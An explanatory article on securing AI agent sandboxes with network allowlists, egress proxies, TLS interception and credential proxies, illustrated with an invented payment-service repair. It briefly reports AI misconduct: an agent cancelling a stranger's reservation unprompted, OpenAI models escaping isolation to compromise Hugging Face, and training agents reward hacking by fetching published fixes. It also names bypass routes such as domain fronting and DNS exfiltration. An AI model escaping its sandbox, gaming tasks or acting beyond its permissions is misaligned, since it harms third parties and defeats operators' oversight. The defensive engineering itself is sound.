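# Network allowlists for AI agent sandboxes: domain filtering and the separation of build and operational environments

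## How a sandboxed agent reaches the network

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model chooses an action, and the program around it carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit.

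A coding agent installs software and runs code that nobody has reviewed, so operators usually put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine where code can reach only what the operator has made available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions. Sandboxing also reduces how often people must approve commands. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

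Most agents still need some network access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that agents install dependencies (the software libraries a program relies on) and interact with services. It also warns that an agent with unrestricted access can harm outside systems through its behaviour or the number of its requests, and can reward hack, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as looking up the answer. The common compromise is a network allowlist, which lists the destinations the operator permits for egress (traffic leaving the sandbox).

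### Why files and network need separate walls

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a file, a web page or a third-party extension. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the user's orders and may follow the planted instructions as if the user had given them.

Pirch and colleagues judge that making models resistant to such manipulation "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future". They therefore treat the model as untrusted and look for protections that hold even when an attacker controls its output. A sandbox can provide such protection only if it restricts access to both files and the network.

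Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, the credentials that log a user in to other machines. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. According to the company's documentation, if the agent can write to the files that configure a user's command line, or to folders that hold executable programs, a process outside the sandbox may later run what the agent wrote, without the sandbox's network rules.

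According to the mid-2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the working directory but can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Unless users deny access to those files, they rely on the network rules to keep the credentials from leaving.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sets an agent to repair a payment service written in Python. Refunds are failing, probably because of an outdated library. The whole agent program runs inside the sandbox, which also holds the service's source code, some configuration files and a key to the payment provider's test system. The company, the service and the host names are invented, and internet standards reserve the ending ".example" for documentation.

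| Host name | What it is | Why the agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `index.example` | Package index | Lists the available versions of each library |
| `files.example` | Package file host | Supplies the library files themselves |
| `code.example` | Source-code host | Holds the project and receives the repair |
| `model.example` | Model endpoint | Runs the language model that the agent program calls at every step |
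| `test.pay.example` | Payment test interface | Accepts trial payments and refunds that move no money |

PyPI, Python's public package registry, serves its listings and its files from different host names, so installations fail if an operator approves only the host for listings. The model endpoint is on the allowlist because the agent program runs inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, by contrast, confines only shell commands and the programs they start, so calls to the model come from outside the sandbox and need no entry.

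A five-entry allowlist is short, but identifying the right entries takes some work. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs agents in small virtual machines and supplies presets listing the hosts that common jobs need.

### One request, from name to page

The agent starts by running a package installer, which has to fetch a library's listing from `index.example`. The fetch takes five steps, and a filter outside the sandbox can read some of them.

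1. Name lookup. The installer has a name but needs a numerical network address. It sends the name to a resolver, the service that turns domain names into addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS), and gets back one or more addresses. These queries traditionally travel unencrypted, so a filter on the route can read the name. An operator who runs the resolver can also refuse to answer for names off the list.

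2. Connection to an address. The installer opens a connection to one of those addresses, normally on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. A filter can read the address and the port. It cannot read a name at this point, and the address may be a poor substitute, because hosting companies often serve many unrelated sites from one address.

3. TLS server name. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In its opening message the installer states the host name it wants, so that a server with many sites can pick the right one. Encryption has usually not begun, so a filter can read the name, although an extension called Encrypted Client Hello conceals it. The client supplies this name itself, and nothing in the message proves that the name belongs with the address.

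4. Certificate check. The server replies with a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that links a host name to the server's cryptographic key. The installer checks that the name is the one it wanted and that it trusts the authority. Under TLS 1.3, the current version, the certificate travels encrypted, and a filter that does not decrypt traffic cannot read it.

5. HTTP request. Now the installer sends the request itself: a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), the host name once more, the path of the page, and sometimes a body of data. All of this travels inside the encrypted channel. From outside, a filter can observe how much data passes and when.

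The certificate check protects the installer from an impostor server. The operator cannot rely on it to restrain the agent, because the check runs inside the sandbox and a compromised agent can use software that skips it.

The information available to a filter depends on where it sits. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks the operations an agent's programs request from the operating system. The paper notes that at this level, an installation from a package registry looks the same as a leak to an attacker's server, because each is a connection to some address on port 443. A filter that waits for the first data has more information. The system in *Connection Escrow* (2026) holds up to the first 4 KiB of each connection for at most 150 milliseconds before sending anything to the destination. It extracts the method, host and path from unencrypted HTTP and the server name from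 TLS, and classes everything else as opaque.

Many operators instead use an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that permits or refuses outbound requests. The installer tells the proxy which host and port it wants, and the proxy looks up the name and opens the connection. The proxy in *Tracekit Box* looks up the name once, refuses addresses that belong to private networks or to the cloud provider's internal services, and then connects to the same address it checked. Claude Code's built-in proxy also decides by the requested host name and does not decrypt the traffic that follows.

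A proxy restricts only the traffic that passes through it, so a program can bypass it by ignoring its proxy settings. *AgentBouncer* prevents this with an operating system rule that lets a program connect only to the proxy or to its own machine.

The proxy can read the fifth step only by decrypting it, a practice called TLS interception. The operator installs an additional certificate authority in the sandbox, which the proxy uses to impersonate the destination. The proxy can then read the request, apply its rules, and encrypt it again for the real server. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes having to add the new authority to the separate lists of trusted authorities that the operating system and individual programming languages keep. Programs that accept only one particular certificate still do not work with interception.

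### Default deny

A network filter needs a rule for destinations that nobody anticipated. Under default deny, it blocks every destination except those on an allowlist. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents, blocks any outbound connection that doesn't match a declared policy, and NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (2026) calls this the baseline for every sandbox. A denylist does the reverse, blocking the destinations it lists and permitting the rest.

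*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who argued that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. Allowlists are attractive because their mistakes are easy to notice. If the company forgets to list `files.example`, the installation fails within minutes and somebody adds the entry, whereas nothing fails when a denylist omits a harmful host, so the operator may never find out.

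Some allowlist entries permit more than others. In *Tracekit Box*, a plain host name permits ordinary encrypted and unencrypted web traffic to that host, a host name with a port permits only that port, and a wildcard permits all subdomains. A wildcard for `*.pay.example` would save the company from listing each subdomain, but it would also permit access to the live payment system if the provider ran it at `live.pay.example`.

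More detailed policies also specify the order of their rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a list of allow and deny rules on host, path and method, followed by presets for common package registries and a final rule that denies everything else. Narrow deny rules come before a broad preset, so the policy can block particular packages while leaving the rest of the registry open.

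Products also differ in how they handle domains that aren't on the allowlist. Claude Code starts with no approved domains and prompts the user the first time a command needs one, but an administrator can block unlisted domains without a prompt. Prompts make the allowlist's strictness depend on how carefully users answer, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

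### What the operator wants to prevent

Egress rules serve three aims, and a rule that works for one may do little for another.

The most familiar purpose of an allowlist is to prevent exfiltration, which means moving data out of an environment without permission. GitLab (2026) observes that operators built most egress lists for this purpose. In the example, the source code and the test key are most obviously at risk. A short allowlist works well against exfiltration as long as outsiders cannot collect data from the approved hosts. That condition is hard to meet with `code.example`, where any account holder can store files.

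Hostile content can also enter the sandbox, either as malicious software in a package or as text that carries a prompt injection, and limits on uploads do not stop it. An allowlist reduces the number of sources but does not vet what an approved source supplies, and a public package index distributes the work of many strangers. People who train or test agents also have to worry about harmless content, because it may contain the answer to the task. *Avalon-M1* notes that a package registry can be a route to the published fix for the fault the agent is supposed to repair, so an operator has to consider the task as well as the host when writing the policy.

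An agent's requests can also affect outside systems directly, by deleting a record, placing an order or overloading a server, even if they carry no secret out and bring no malware in. In one case that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, collected in August 2026, a consumer agent built on Anthropic's Claude cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, unprompted, through a booking interface that did not check who had the right to cancel. In most of the cases the coalition lists, the agent used network access that the operator had provided on purpose or had left open through misconfiguration, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. Escapes do occur, however. In July 2026, OpenAI models circumvented their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

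That pattern is a concern for anyone who relies on an allowlist alone. The list controls which hosts the agent may contact, so it allows harmful actions at an approved host as well as useful ones. For the payment company, a fix to its own project and an unwanted change to someone else's would both go to `code.example`, and the list would allow both.

### Four positions

Engineers disagree about how far to go beyond a domain allowlist. Some argue that blocking all traffic except to a few approved host names removes most of the exposure and is manageable for an ordinary team. Others want a proxy to decrypt the traffic and check each request's method, path and content, because a single host can serve both harmless and harmful requests. A third group would fetch and prepare software in a build environment with the network access this requires, then run the agent in a separate operational environment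 with far less access. A fourth group would keep the agent offline and give it stored copies of what it needs. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for the company's most advanced models.

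## The case for a short list of approved domains

An operator who approves five host names blocks every other server on the internet with a single rule. With open egress, malicious code in the payment company's sandbox could send the source code to any public server, including one that an attacker set up an hour ago. With the allowlist, the data has to leave through a package index, a file host, a code host, a model endpoint or a payment test system. Some of those routes may work, but the attacker has to find one and can no longer send the data directly to their own server.

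The list blocks connections to unapproved domains even if nobody has recognised an attack. The connection fails whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction, installed a package that sends data to its author, or misread a configuration file and called the wrong service. Anthropic contrasts its sandbox with permission checks, which evaluate a command before it runs. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

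A short list is also easier for people to check. Even an engineer with no training in networks can look at five host names and ask why each one is there. The University of Cambridge tells its developers to start from a standard preset and keep each project's list in that project's repository. A colleague then reviews each new domain as a proposed change, whereas nobody else sees the entries that engineers add on their own machines.

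The filter needs only the host name, so the operator does not have to decrypt traffic or make every program in the sandbox trust a new certificate authority. Vercel, a hosting company that rents out sandboxes, uses a firewall that reads the TLS server name as a connection opens. The company says that clients for databases such as Redis and Postgres work with this method but would break behind a filter built as an HTTP proxy.

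Cutting off the network completely would be even simpler, but it would rule out a lot of ordinary work. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that an agent may need to clone a repository, install a dependency, call a model, query a database or upload its result. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells the kind of filter the article recommends. The case for a short list rests on reasoning about how the filter works rather than on counts of attacks stopped. But that reasoning is hard to fault when the alternative is no list at all, which is how several products start.

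### How Claude Code enforces its list

Suppose an engineer runs Claude Code on a laptop and it starts a package installer. The installer's request goes through these steps.

1. The operating system confines the installer. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, or bubblewrap, an open-source isolation tool, on Linux. Every program the installer starts inherits the same limits.

2. The installer's traffic goes to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, a relay program carries it there. Anthropic states that the restrictions cover all the scripts and programs a command starts, which implies that they have no direct route out.

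3. The proxy compares the requested host name with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. A denied domain stays blocked even if a broader wildcard would allow it.

4. If neither list covers the host, Claude Code asks the user. Approval adds the host to the allowed list, so later commands can reach it without another prompt.

5. If an administrator has limited the list to centrally managed entries, Claude Code skips the prompt and blocks the host.

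The proxy allows or blocks each host as a whole, so once the user approves `code.example`, it allows both downloads from that host and uploads to it.

The approval prompt makes the sandbox easy to adopt, since nobody has to write a list before starting. But someone who hurriedly approves a host to get past one failed installation leaves it open for later work, and after a few months the list may contain hosts that nobody remembers approving.

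Central management prevents that drift. Claude Code normally combines list settings from the organisation, the user and the project, so a developer can add entries to the administrator's list. With the managed-only setting, it ignores domains from every source except the organisation. The sandbox also stops commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, so the agent's code cannot extend its own permissions.

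An administrator who wants a firm boundary also has to change other defaults. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox if the user approves. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, but they cannot stop developers from adding to the list of programs that run outside the sandbox, where its domain rules do not apply. Those rules also do not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules.

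### Which products start open

The current documentation from Anthropic, Docker and Vercel describes quite different starting points. Docker offers sandboxes both on the user's computer and on its own hosted platform.

| Product | A new sandbox starts | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Closed | No approved domains, and a prompt for each new host |
| Claude Code cloud environments | Closed, with a long default list | Package registries, code hosts, cloud platforms and other development services |
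| Docker on the user's computer | As the user chooses | Open, Balanced (a default list) or Locked Down (no default list) |
| Docker's hosted platform | Open | Any host, until someone turns off the Open preset |
| Vercel Sandbox | Open | Any public host, until the user sets a policy |

Anthropic gives a new cloud environment "Limited" access with package managers included, which allows more than a hundred entries. An earlier version of the list, in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, has groups for version control, container registries, cloud platforms, Linux distributions and monitoring services, among others. Several entries are wildcards over very large services, such as `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`. Amazon's and Cloudflare's customers rent storage under those companies' domains, so the wildcards also cover strangers' buckets. Users can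 turn off the default list and write their own.

Some traffic in these cloud environments doesn't go through the list. GitHub operations use a separate proxy, and connectors to outside tools run through Anthropic's servers. If the user stores a key for a host, the session can generally reach that host even if it isn't on the list. Anyone reviewing an environment therefore has to check its stored keys and connectors as well as its domains.

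Docker's *Local policy* explains that the command-line tool on the user's own computer asks for a preset if the user hasn't already set one. In the guide's August 2026 version, the prompt had Balanced already highlighted. Balanced approves AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Under Balanced or Locked Down, the proxy blocks a request to an unlisted domain and asks the user to approve it. Docker's kits, which are ready-made configurations for particular agents, add their own network rules under any preset, so even Locked Down may allow some domains.

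Docker's hosted platform, by contrast, starts accounts with the Open preset marked "Always applied", according to Docker's *Network policies*. Adding the Balanced preset doesn't restrict access, because the platform allows a destination if any one rule allows it. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* states that cloud sandboxes do not inherit the rules a developer wrote locally. A developer who works under Locked Down on a laptop could move the same project to the cloud and get an open sandbox.

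Outbound internet access is a common default elsewhere. E2B's *Internet access* describes it as the default for every sandbox, and Cursor gives its cloud coding agents internet access unless the customer configures limits. Other services offer a preset level between no access and full access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the guide for its Codex coding agent, describes a preset called "Common dependencies". Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a level of the same name that includes `amazonaws.com`. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes how users build a list from named groups, such as one for Python, and add individual hosts.

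A preset has to serve thousands of different projects, so it is bound to allow more than any one of them needs. Docker warns that entries in its own defaults, such as `*.googleapis.com`, cover many services beyond AI, and it advises users to remove what they don't need. The argument for a short list therefore supports using these presets only as a starting point for users to trim.

### Drafting the list from a recording

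An operator can find out what a task uses by running it and recording every host it contacts. There are two ways to do this, with different risks.

One way to build a short list of approved domains is to leave the network open and read the log afterwards. An experimental version of Docker's sandbox, documented in *Network policies* in March 2026, logged each host with its port, the number of requests, the time of the latest request and the rule that had allowed or blocked it. In Docker's sample log, a rule for `*.githubusercontent.com` had let through requests to only one host, `raw.githubusercontent.com`. A reviewer who compares the rule with the host can replace the wildcard with the exact name.

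An open recording leaves the sandbox unprotected while it runs. A malicious dependency can send data out during the recording, and its server then appears in the log as if the task needed it. The operator should record with test credentials and a known set of packages, and should know why the task needs each host before approving it.

The other way is to start closed and add hosts when the task fails without them. For Docker, the developer blog Arrange Act Assert recommends starting with Balanced, waiting for a block message and adding that host, instead of guessing in advance which servers the project might touch. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a similar process in OpenShell, which blocks a request to an unlisted host and sends it to an operator for approval or denial. ShoreGuard, a separate project that manages OpenShell sandboxes, turns each blocked request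 into a draft rule. According to ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow*, the reviewer can approve the draft, reject it or edit it first, for instance by narrowing the path.

Starting with a closed network is safer but slower, since an installation may stop at one missing host and then at another. It also tempts people to approve access without reviewing it. ShoreGuard has a button that approves all pending drafts at once, so whatever was recorded becomes policy if nobody reads the drafts first.

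Either kind of recording covers only the runs the operator made, so it will not include a rare error path or a download that moves to another server next month. The operator should also record the whole system, including the agent program if it runs inside the sandbox. Docker's March 2026 guide gave an example list limited to package managers, then warned that this list would block a coding agent from reaching its own model.

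The operator can test the draft before giving the agent any work. The August 2026 version of Docker's command-line tool could report whether the current policy would allow a given host. The test should include a few hosts that the policy ought to block, such as the live payment system, as well as those it ought to allow.

### Exact names and wildcards

A wildcard approves names that nobody has checked, including names that do not exist yet, while an exact name covers only the host the reviewer checked. If the payment provider launches a service at a new subdomain next year, `*.pay.example` will already cover it.

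Products also interpret the same pattern differently. In Claude Code's cloud environments, `*.example.com` covers every subdomain, and Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* also describes it as covering subdomains at any depth. On Docker's hosted platform it covers only one level, so it matches `api.example.com` but not `v2.api.example.com`, and matching both requires two asterisks. Neither Docker nor Vercel counts `example.com` itself as a match. An operator who copies a list from one product to another may allow more domains than intended or block ones the task needs.

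Vercel also accepts a wildcard in the middle of a name. The pattern `www.*.com` matches `www.example.com`, and by the same rule it matches the `www` host of any other .com domain. Anyone can register a .com domain, so including this pattern is almost the same as having no allowlist.

Exceptions need the same care. On Docker's hosted platform, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. The payment company could allow `*.pay.example` and deny `live.pay.example`, but it could not deny the whole group and allow one member. In the March 2026 version, the most specific pattern took precedence, so both arrangements worked. That version also used "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except the destinations it names, which is the reverse of the usual meaning, so anyone who reuses an old configuration should check which kind of policy it contains. Even where a deny exception works,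 it has the weakness of any denylist, because it blocks only the destinations someone thought to list.

Exact names break more often than wildcards. CodeRabbit, which makes a code-review tool, warns that GitHub can redirect release downloads to other domains, and advises customers to follow GitHub's current guidance rather than rely on one host name. The operator can usually handle this by listing several exact hosts. If the names change too often for that, a wildcard is safer on a domain where only the provider publishes than on one where customers choose their own subdomains.

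Vercel recommends "narrow, single-purpose hostnames" on infrastructure that does not serve other sites. Adding a port number, as in `example.com:443`, narrows an entry further.

### What to ask of each entry

A recording shows that a task contacts a host, but not that the host is safe to approve. The reviewer can learn most of what else they need to know by asking a few questions.

Whether a host belongs on the allowlist depends partly on who can write to it. If outsiders can create accounts and upload files, attackers can use the host to receive stolen data or supply hostile instructions. Docker gives `github.com` as an example, because approving it also approves everything its users have put there.

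Whether a host belongs on the list depends partly on what it can fetch or send on someone else's behalf. A service that imports a project from any web address, or sends notifications to an address the user chooses, can contact servers that the sandbox cannot. Tuttle lists a trusted package service that becomes a relay as one of the ways around a sandbox.

If an approved domain requires a key, the operator should give the agent one with as few rights as the task allows or, better, keep the key outside the sandbox. Anthropic's cloud environments and Vercel's firewall can both add a stored key to a request after it has left the virtual machine, so code inside never holds a copy. This protects the operator's own key, but the host will still accept other people's keys, and a domain filter can't distinguish between accounts.

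Finally, each entry needs an owner and an expiry date. The owner is whoever can explain why the entry exists and will notice if it is no longer needed. The expiry date means somebody has to justify keeping a host on the list. Otherwise the host stays approved until somebody argues for removing it, and few people will risk breaking a working project to do that. If the list is a file in the repository, as at Cambridge, a scheduled check can report expired entries.

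### Cutting the payment company's list

Suppose the engineer at the payment company first writes a list meant never to fail, combining a preset with guesses. Six of its ten entries are wildcards. A trial run with test credentials then shows which hosts the repair contacts.

| Broad entry | Narrow entry | What the cut removes |
|---|---|---|
| `*.cloud.example` | None | Storage and servers that any customer of a cloud provider can rent |
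| `*.metrics.example` | None | A usage-reporting service that the installer contacts |
| `*.pay.example` | `test.pay.example` | The live payment system and the account dashboard |
| `code.example`, `*.code.example` | `code.example` | Subdomains where users publish websites and text snippets |
| `index.example`, `*.index.example` | `index.example` | The host where authors upload new packages |
| `model.example`, `*.model.example` | `model.example` | The model provider's file storage and administration pages |
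| `files.example` | `files.example` | Nothing |

The cloud wildcard came with the preset, and the log contains no requests to it. Deleting it disrupts nothing and removes the largest security gap in the list, because an attacker could have rented storage at a domain it matches within minutes.

The reporting service is harder to judge because the installer sends it usage statistics on every run, so it appears in the log. The engineer blocks the host and repeats the trial. The installation still succeeds, so the engineer removes the entry, which a list copied straight from the log would have kept.

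The agent is supposed to hold only a test key, but old configuration files sometimes contain live ones. Narrowing the payment entry in the allowlist prevents the agent from connecting to `live.pay.example` to use any live key it finds.

Five exact names remain, and the engineer asks the same questions about each. Anyone can publish on the package index, so both package hosts may supply hostile code. But the agent needs no account there, and the upload host is no longer on the list. The payment test system accepts the test key and moves no money. However, it can send notifications to an address that the account holder sets, so the engineer issues a key that can't change that setting. The model endpoint also needs a key, and the engineer picks one with a spending limit and no access to stored files.

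The code host is the riskiest domain to approve because any account holder can write to it, it can import projects from other sites, and it accepts any user's credentials. The engineer limits the agent's own token to the payment project, but a domain list cannot restrict which projects the agent reaches on the host. Allowing the company's project while blocking a stranger's requires rules that check the request itself.

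| Final entry | Reason | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `index.example:443` | Library listings | Platform team | 31 January 2027 |
| `files.example:443` | Library files | Platform team | 31 January 2027 |
| `code.example:443` | Fetch the project and submit the repair | Payments team | 30 November 2026 |
| `model.example:443` | Model calls at every step | Platform team | 31 January 2027 |
| `test.pay.example:443` | Trial refunds | Payments team | 31 October 2026 |

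The entries for the repair expire first, because the company expects to finish it within weeks. If the next task doesn't involve refunds, the payment host comes off the list without anyone having to remember to remove it.

### Limits the vendors state

The companies that sell these filters are fairly open about the filters' limits. Anthropic writes that its sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". The company makes customers responsible for approving only domains they trust, and warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can allow data exfiltration.

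All three vendors identify domain fronting as a weakness in the filter. A client gives an approved host name when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites share infrastructure and the server accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site the operator never approved. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests but that its own firewall does not prevent them by default. Docker called the problem "inherent to HTTPS proxying" in its March 2026 guide. For customers who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that decrypts traffic.

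A domain list can also allow more traffic than its entries suggest. On E2B's platform, a sandbox with a domain list can contact a DNS server, by default the public one at 8.8.8.8. According to E2B, the rule allows all traffic to that server, not only DNS queries. Vercel cautions against mixing domain names with address ranges, because code can reach any address in an approved range directly, regardless of the domain rules. A policy that contains only address ranges lets the sandbox look up any host name, so code can send data out inside the DNS queries.

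Docker advises customers to treat network rules as one layer of protection, with the virtual machine as the main barrier between the agent and the computer. The University of Cambridge, which uses Docker's sandboxes, reminds its developers that an agent can misuse a service it is allowed to reach, and that they still have to review the agent's changes before merging them.

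## The case for checking each request, not only the domain

If the payment company approves `code.example`, it permits both the repair and an upload of the source code to a stranger's project. Engineers who favour request checks therefore want each rule to cover the host, the path, the HTTP method, the program making the connection and the credential it uses.

On a code host, the path is the most useful of these. A rule can allow requests under the path of the company's own project and block the rest of the site. The method is less useful because Git, the version-control program that most code hosts support, sends POST requests both to fetch a project and to upload changes. Blocking POST would stop the agent from fetching its own code, and allowing POST everywhere would permit uploads to any project. But the paths differ, ending in `git-upload-pack` for a fetch (the server does the uploading)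 and `git-receive-pack` for an upload. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, which documents OpenShell's policy files, includes an example rule that allows POST only on the fetching path.

### How a proxy reads an encrypted request

Checking paths and methods requires TLS interception. Before the agent starts, the operator adds a new certificate authority to those the sandbox trusts and keeps that authority's private key with the proxy, outside the sandbox. When the payment service's tests send a request for a trial refund, the interception works as follows.

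1. The test program asks the proxy for a connection to `test.pay.example` on port 443. The proxy checks the host and port, and can refuse at this point.

2. The program starts a TLS connection. The proxy answers in place of the payment provider, with a certificate for `test.pay.example` that it has signed with its own authority. The program accepts the certificate because the sandbox trusts that authority.

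3. The program sends its request. The proxy holds the other end of the encrypted channel, so it can read the method, path, headers and body.

4. The proxy applies its rules. If they don't allow the request, the program gets an error and the provider receives nothing.

5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy opens a second TLS connection, to the real provider, and checks the provider's certificate. The program can't make this check itself, because it only ever receives the proxy's certificate. A proxy that skipped the check would expose every program in the sandbox to impostor servers.

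6. The proxy encrypts the request again, sends it to the provider and returns the response. It checks any further requests on the same connection in the same way.

*Codex CLI Network Proxy* describes a similar sequence in OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes two more precautions. OpenShell creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox at startup, so a key stolen from one proxy session would be useless against another sandbox. It also addresses domain fronting by requiring the host name inside the request to match the destination of the connection.

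### What a rule can match

*Avalon-M1* adopted request rules because its agents were downloading the answers. The model trained on software faults that the original developers had already fixed, with those fixes removed from the sandbox's copies of the code. In a later audit of one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the published fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. Cutting off the network was not always possible, because preparing a task involved cloning projects and installing dependencies.

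Its proxy therefore checks each request inside the TLS tunnel against an ordered list of rules. Tasks in the programming language Go need rules for a public service that supplies Go packages, because the service will provide any later version of the project under repair, including the fixed one. Forks (copies of the project under other owners) offer the same versions. The team's policy first denies the paths for the project and its forks, then applies a preset that allows the rest of the service. Machine-learning tasks get a different policy, which allows model downloads from Hugging Face but denies datasets. The team added these rules because of what the audit found, so the audit figures don't measure how well the rules worked.

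OpenShell also checks which program is making the connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, each block of a policy lists destinations and programs, and a connection passes only if its destination and program both match the same block. The payment company could allow its package installer to contact `index.example` without letting it contact the payment system.

A file name is weak evidence of which program is running, because an agent might replace the file. OpenShell therefore records a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, when it first detects the program in use, and blocks the connection if the fingerprint later changes. NVIDIA warns that a pattern covering every program on the machine defeats the purpose.

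The program check is most useful for single-purpose tools, because even an exact entry can be broad if the program runs other people's code. NVIDIA's sample policy for GitHub and the npm package registry lists Node.js, which executes JavaScript, under both, so any script the agent runs in Node.js meets the program condition. OpenShell also accepts a connection from a program that a listed program started, whether directly or through a chain of other programs, so listing the agent's main program covers most of what the agent launches.

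On some interfaces, a request's method and path don't show what it does. GraphQL, a query language for web services, usually sends every operation to a single path and puts the operation in the request body, so a request to read a project's name and a request to delete the project can differ only in the body. OpenShell can parse GraphQL requests and match the operation's type, name and top-level fields. One of NVIDIA's examples denies `deleteRepository` on an interface that otherwise allows changes. A client can also send only the hash of a query stored on the server, which leaves the proxy no query to parse. OpenShell refuses these requests unless the operator supplies a list of known queries.

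All these rules work only if the traffic passes through a checkpoint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separate network component for each sandbox. The component receives the sandbox's raw network packets and opens its own connections for permitted traffic only, so a program can't avoid the checks by ignoring its proxy settings. It decides what to permit based on the destination, the protocol, the related DNS lookups and, where necessary, the TLS identity. These checks mostly concern the connection, so they are closer to a detailed domain list than to rules on paths and methods, although Beam's sandboxes also support TLS interception. Permitted traffic then goes to a shared egress service, labeled with the sandbox it came from. The service logs requests under that label, so an operator can trace a suspicious request to one sandbox among thousands.

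### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

Any code that can read a key inside the sandbox can use it, and a thief can use it from another computer where none of the operator's rules apply. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 keys in one agent's command-line configuration file, including a GitHub token and credentials for the cloud service that ran its model.

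Maiti's remedy is a credential proxy, a second container that runs beside the agent's and holds the keys. To call a model, the agent sends its request to a local address. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the model provider and returns the response. It also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

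Maiti claims that the proxy eliminates this whole class of exposure. The claim rests on the proxy's design because, according to the paper, the company was still moving to the system that includes it. The company's latest deployed machine image kept credentials in files with tighter permissions. The reasoning holds for keys that only the proxy has, but not for a key that someone leaves in a project file.

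Other products give the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, programs in OpenShell put the placeholder in their requests as they would a key, and the proxy replaces it with the real one on the way out. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, and it rejects any request containing a placeholder it can't resolve. According to varlock, its tool for managing secrets also removes the real key from responses, in case a service repeats it.

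The exchange lets an operator tie a key to particular requests. *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a small open-source tool called fnox, gives an example rule that specifies the secret, host, header, methods and path. Under this rule, the proxy adds the GitHub token only to requests for one owner's projects.

Adding the key at the proxy can also block strangers' keys, which a domain allowlist lets through. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that overwrites the authentication header with the operator's credential. If the service identifies accounts by that header alone, anything the agent uploads goes to the operator's account, even if the agent used a stranger's key. The operator still has to block any other login method the service accepts, such as a key in the URL.

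### Two rules for the payment test interface

Suppose the payment provider's test system accepts new payments at `/payments` and new refunds at `/refunds`, and gives each one its own page underneath. The engineer replaces the entry for `test.pay.example` with two rules:

- The payment service's test program may send POST requests to `/payments` and `/refunds`. The proxy replaces any key in the request with the company's test key.
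- The same program may send GET requests for the page of a single payment or refund. The proxy again supplies the test key.

The proxy refuses every other request to the host.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a trial refund | Passes | The first rule covers the method and path |
| Check the status of that refund | Passes | The second rule covers it |
| Download the list of test customers | Refused | Neither rule covers the path |
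| Change the address for notifications | Refused | Neither rule covers the path |
| Delete a payment | Refused | Neither rule allows the DELETE method |
| Create a refund from the package installer | Refused | Wrong program |
| Create a refund with a stranger's key | Passes | The proxy substitutes the company's key |
| Create a refund with source code in its description | Passes | The rules do not examine the text |

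An allowlist entry for the domain alone would have let all eight requests through. The company had already chosen a key that cannot change the notification address, so a request to change it now has to get past two controls.

The program condition is weaker than it looks in the table. The payment service is written in Python, so a rule would probably have to name the Python interpreter, which also runs any script the agent writes. If the package installer runs in the same interpreter, the proxy can't reliably tell it from the tests, and the refused refund would be allowed too. The engineer would need a separate executable for the tests so that the proxy could tell them apart.

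The refund with source code in its description is harder to block. A proxy could cap the length of the description or search it for known secrets, but a program can still encode data in fields that have to vary, such as the amounts. The credential rule reduces the damage, because the data ends up in the company's own test account. To collect the data, an attacker would need access to that account or a feature of the payment service that passes it on.

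### Are read requests harmless?

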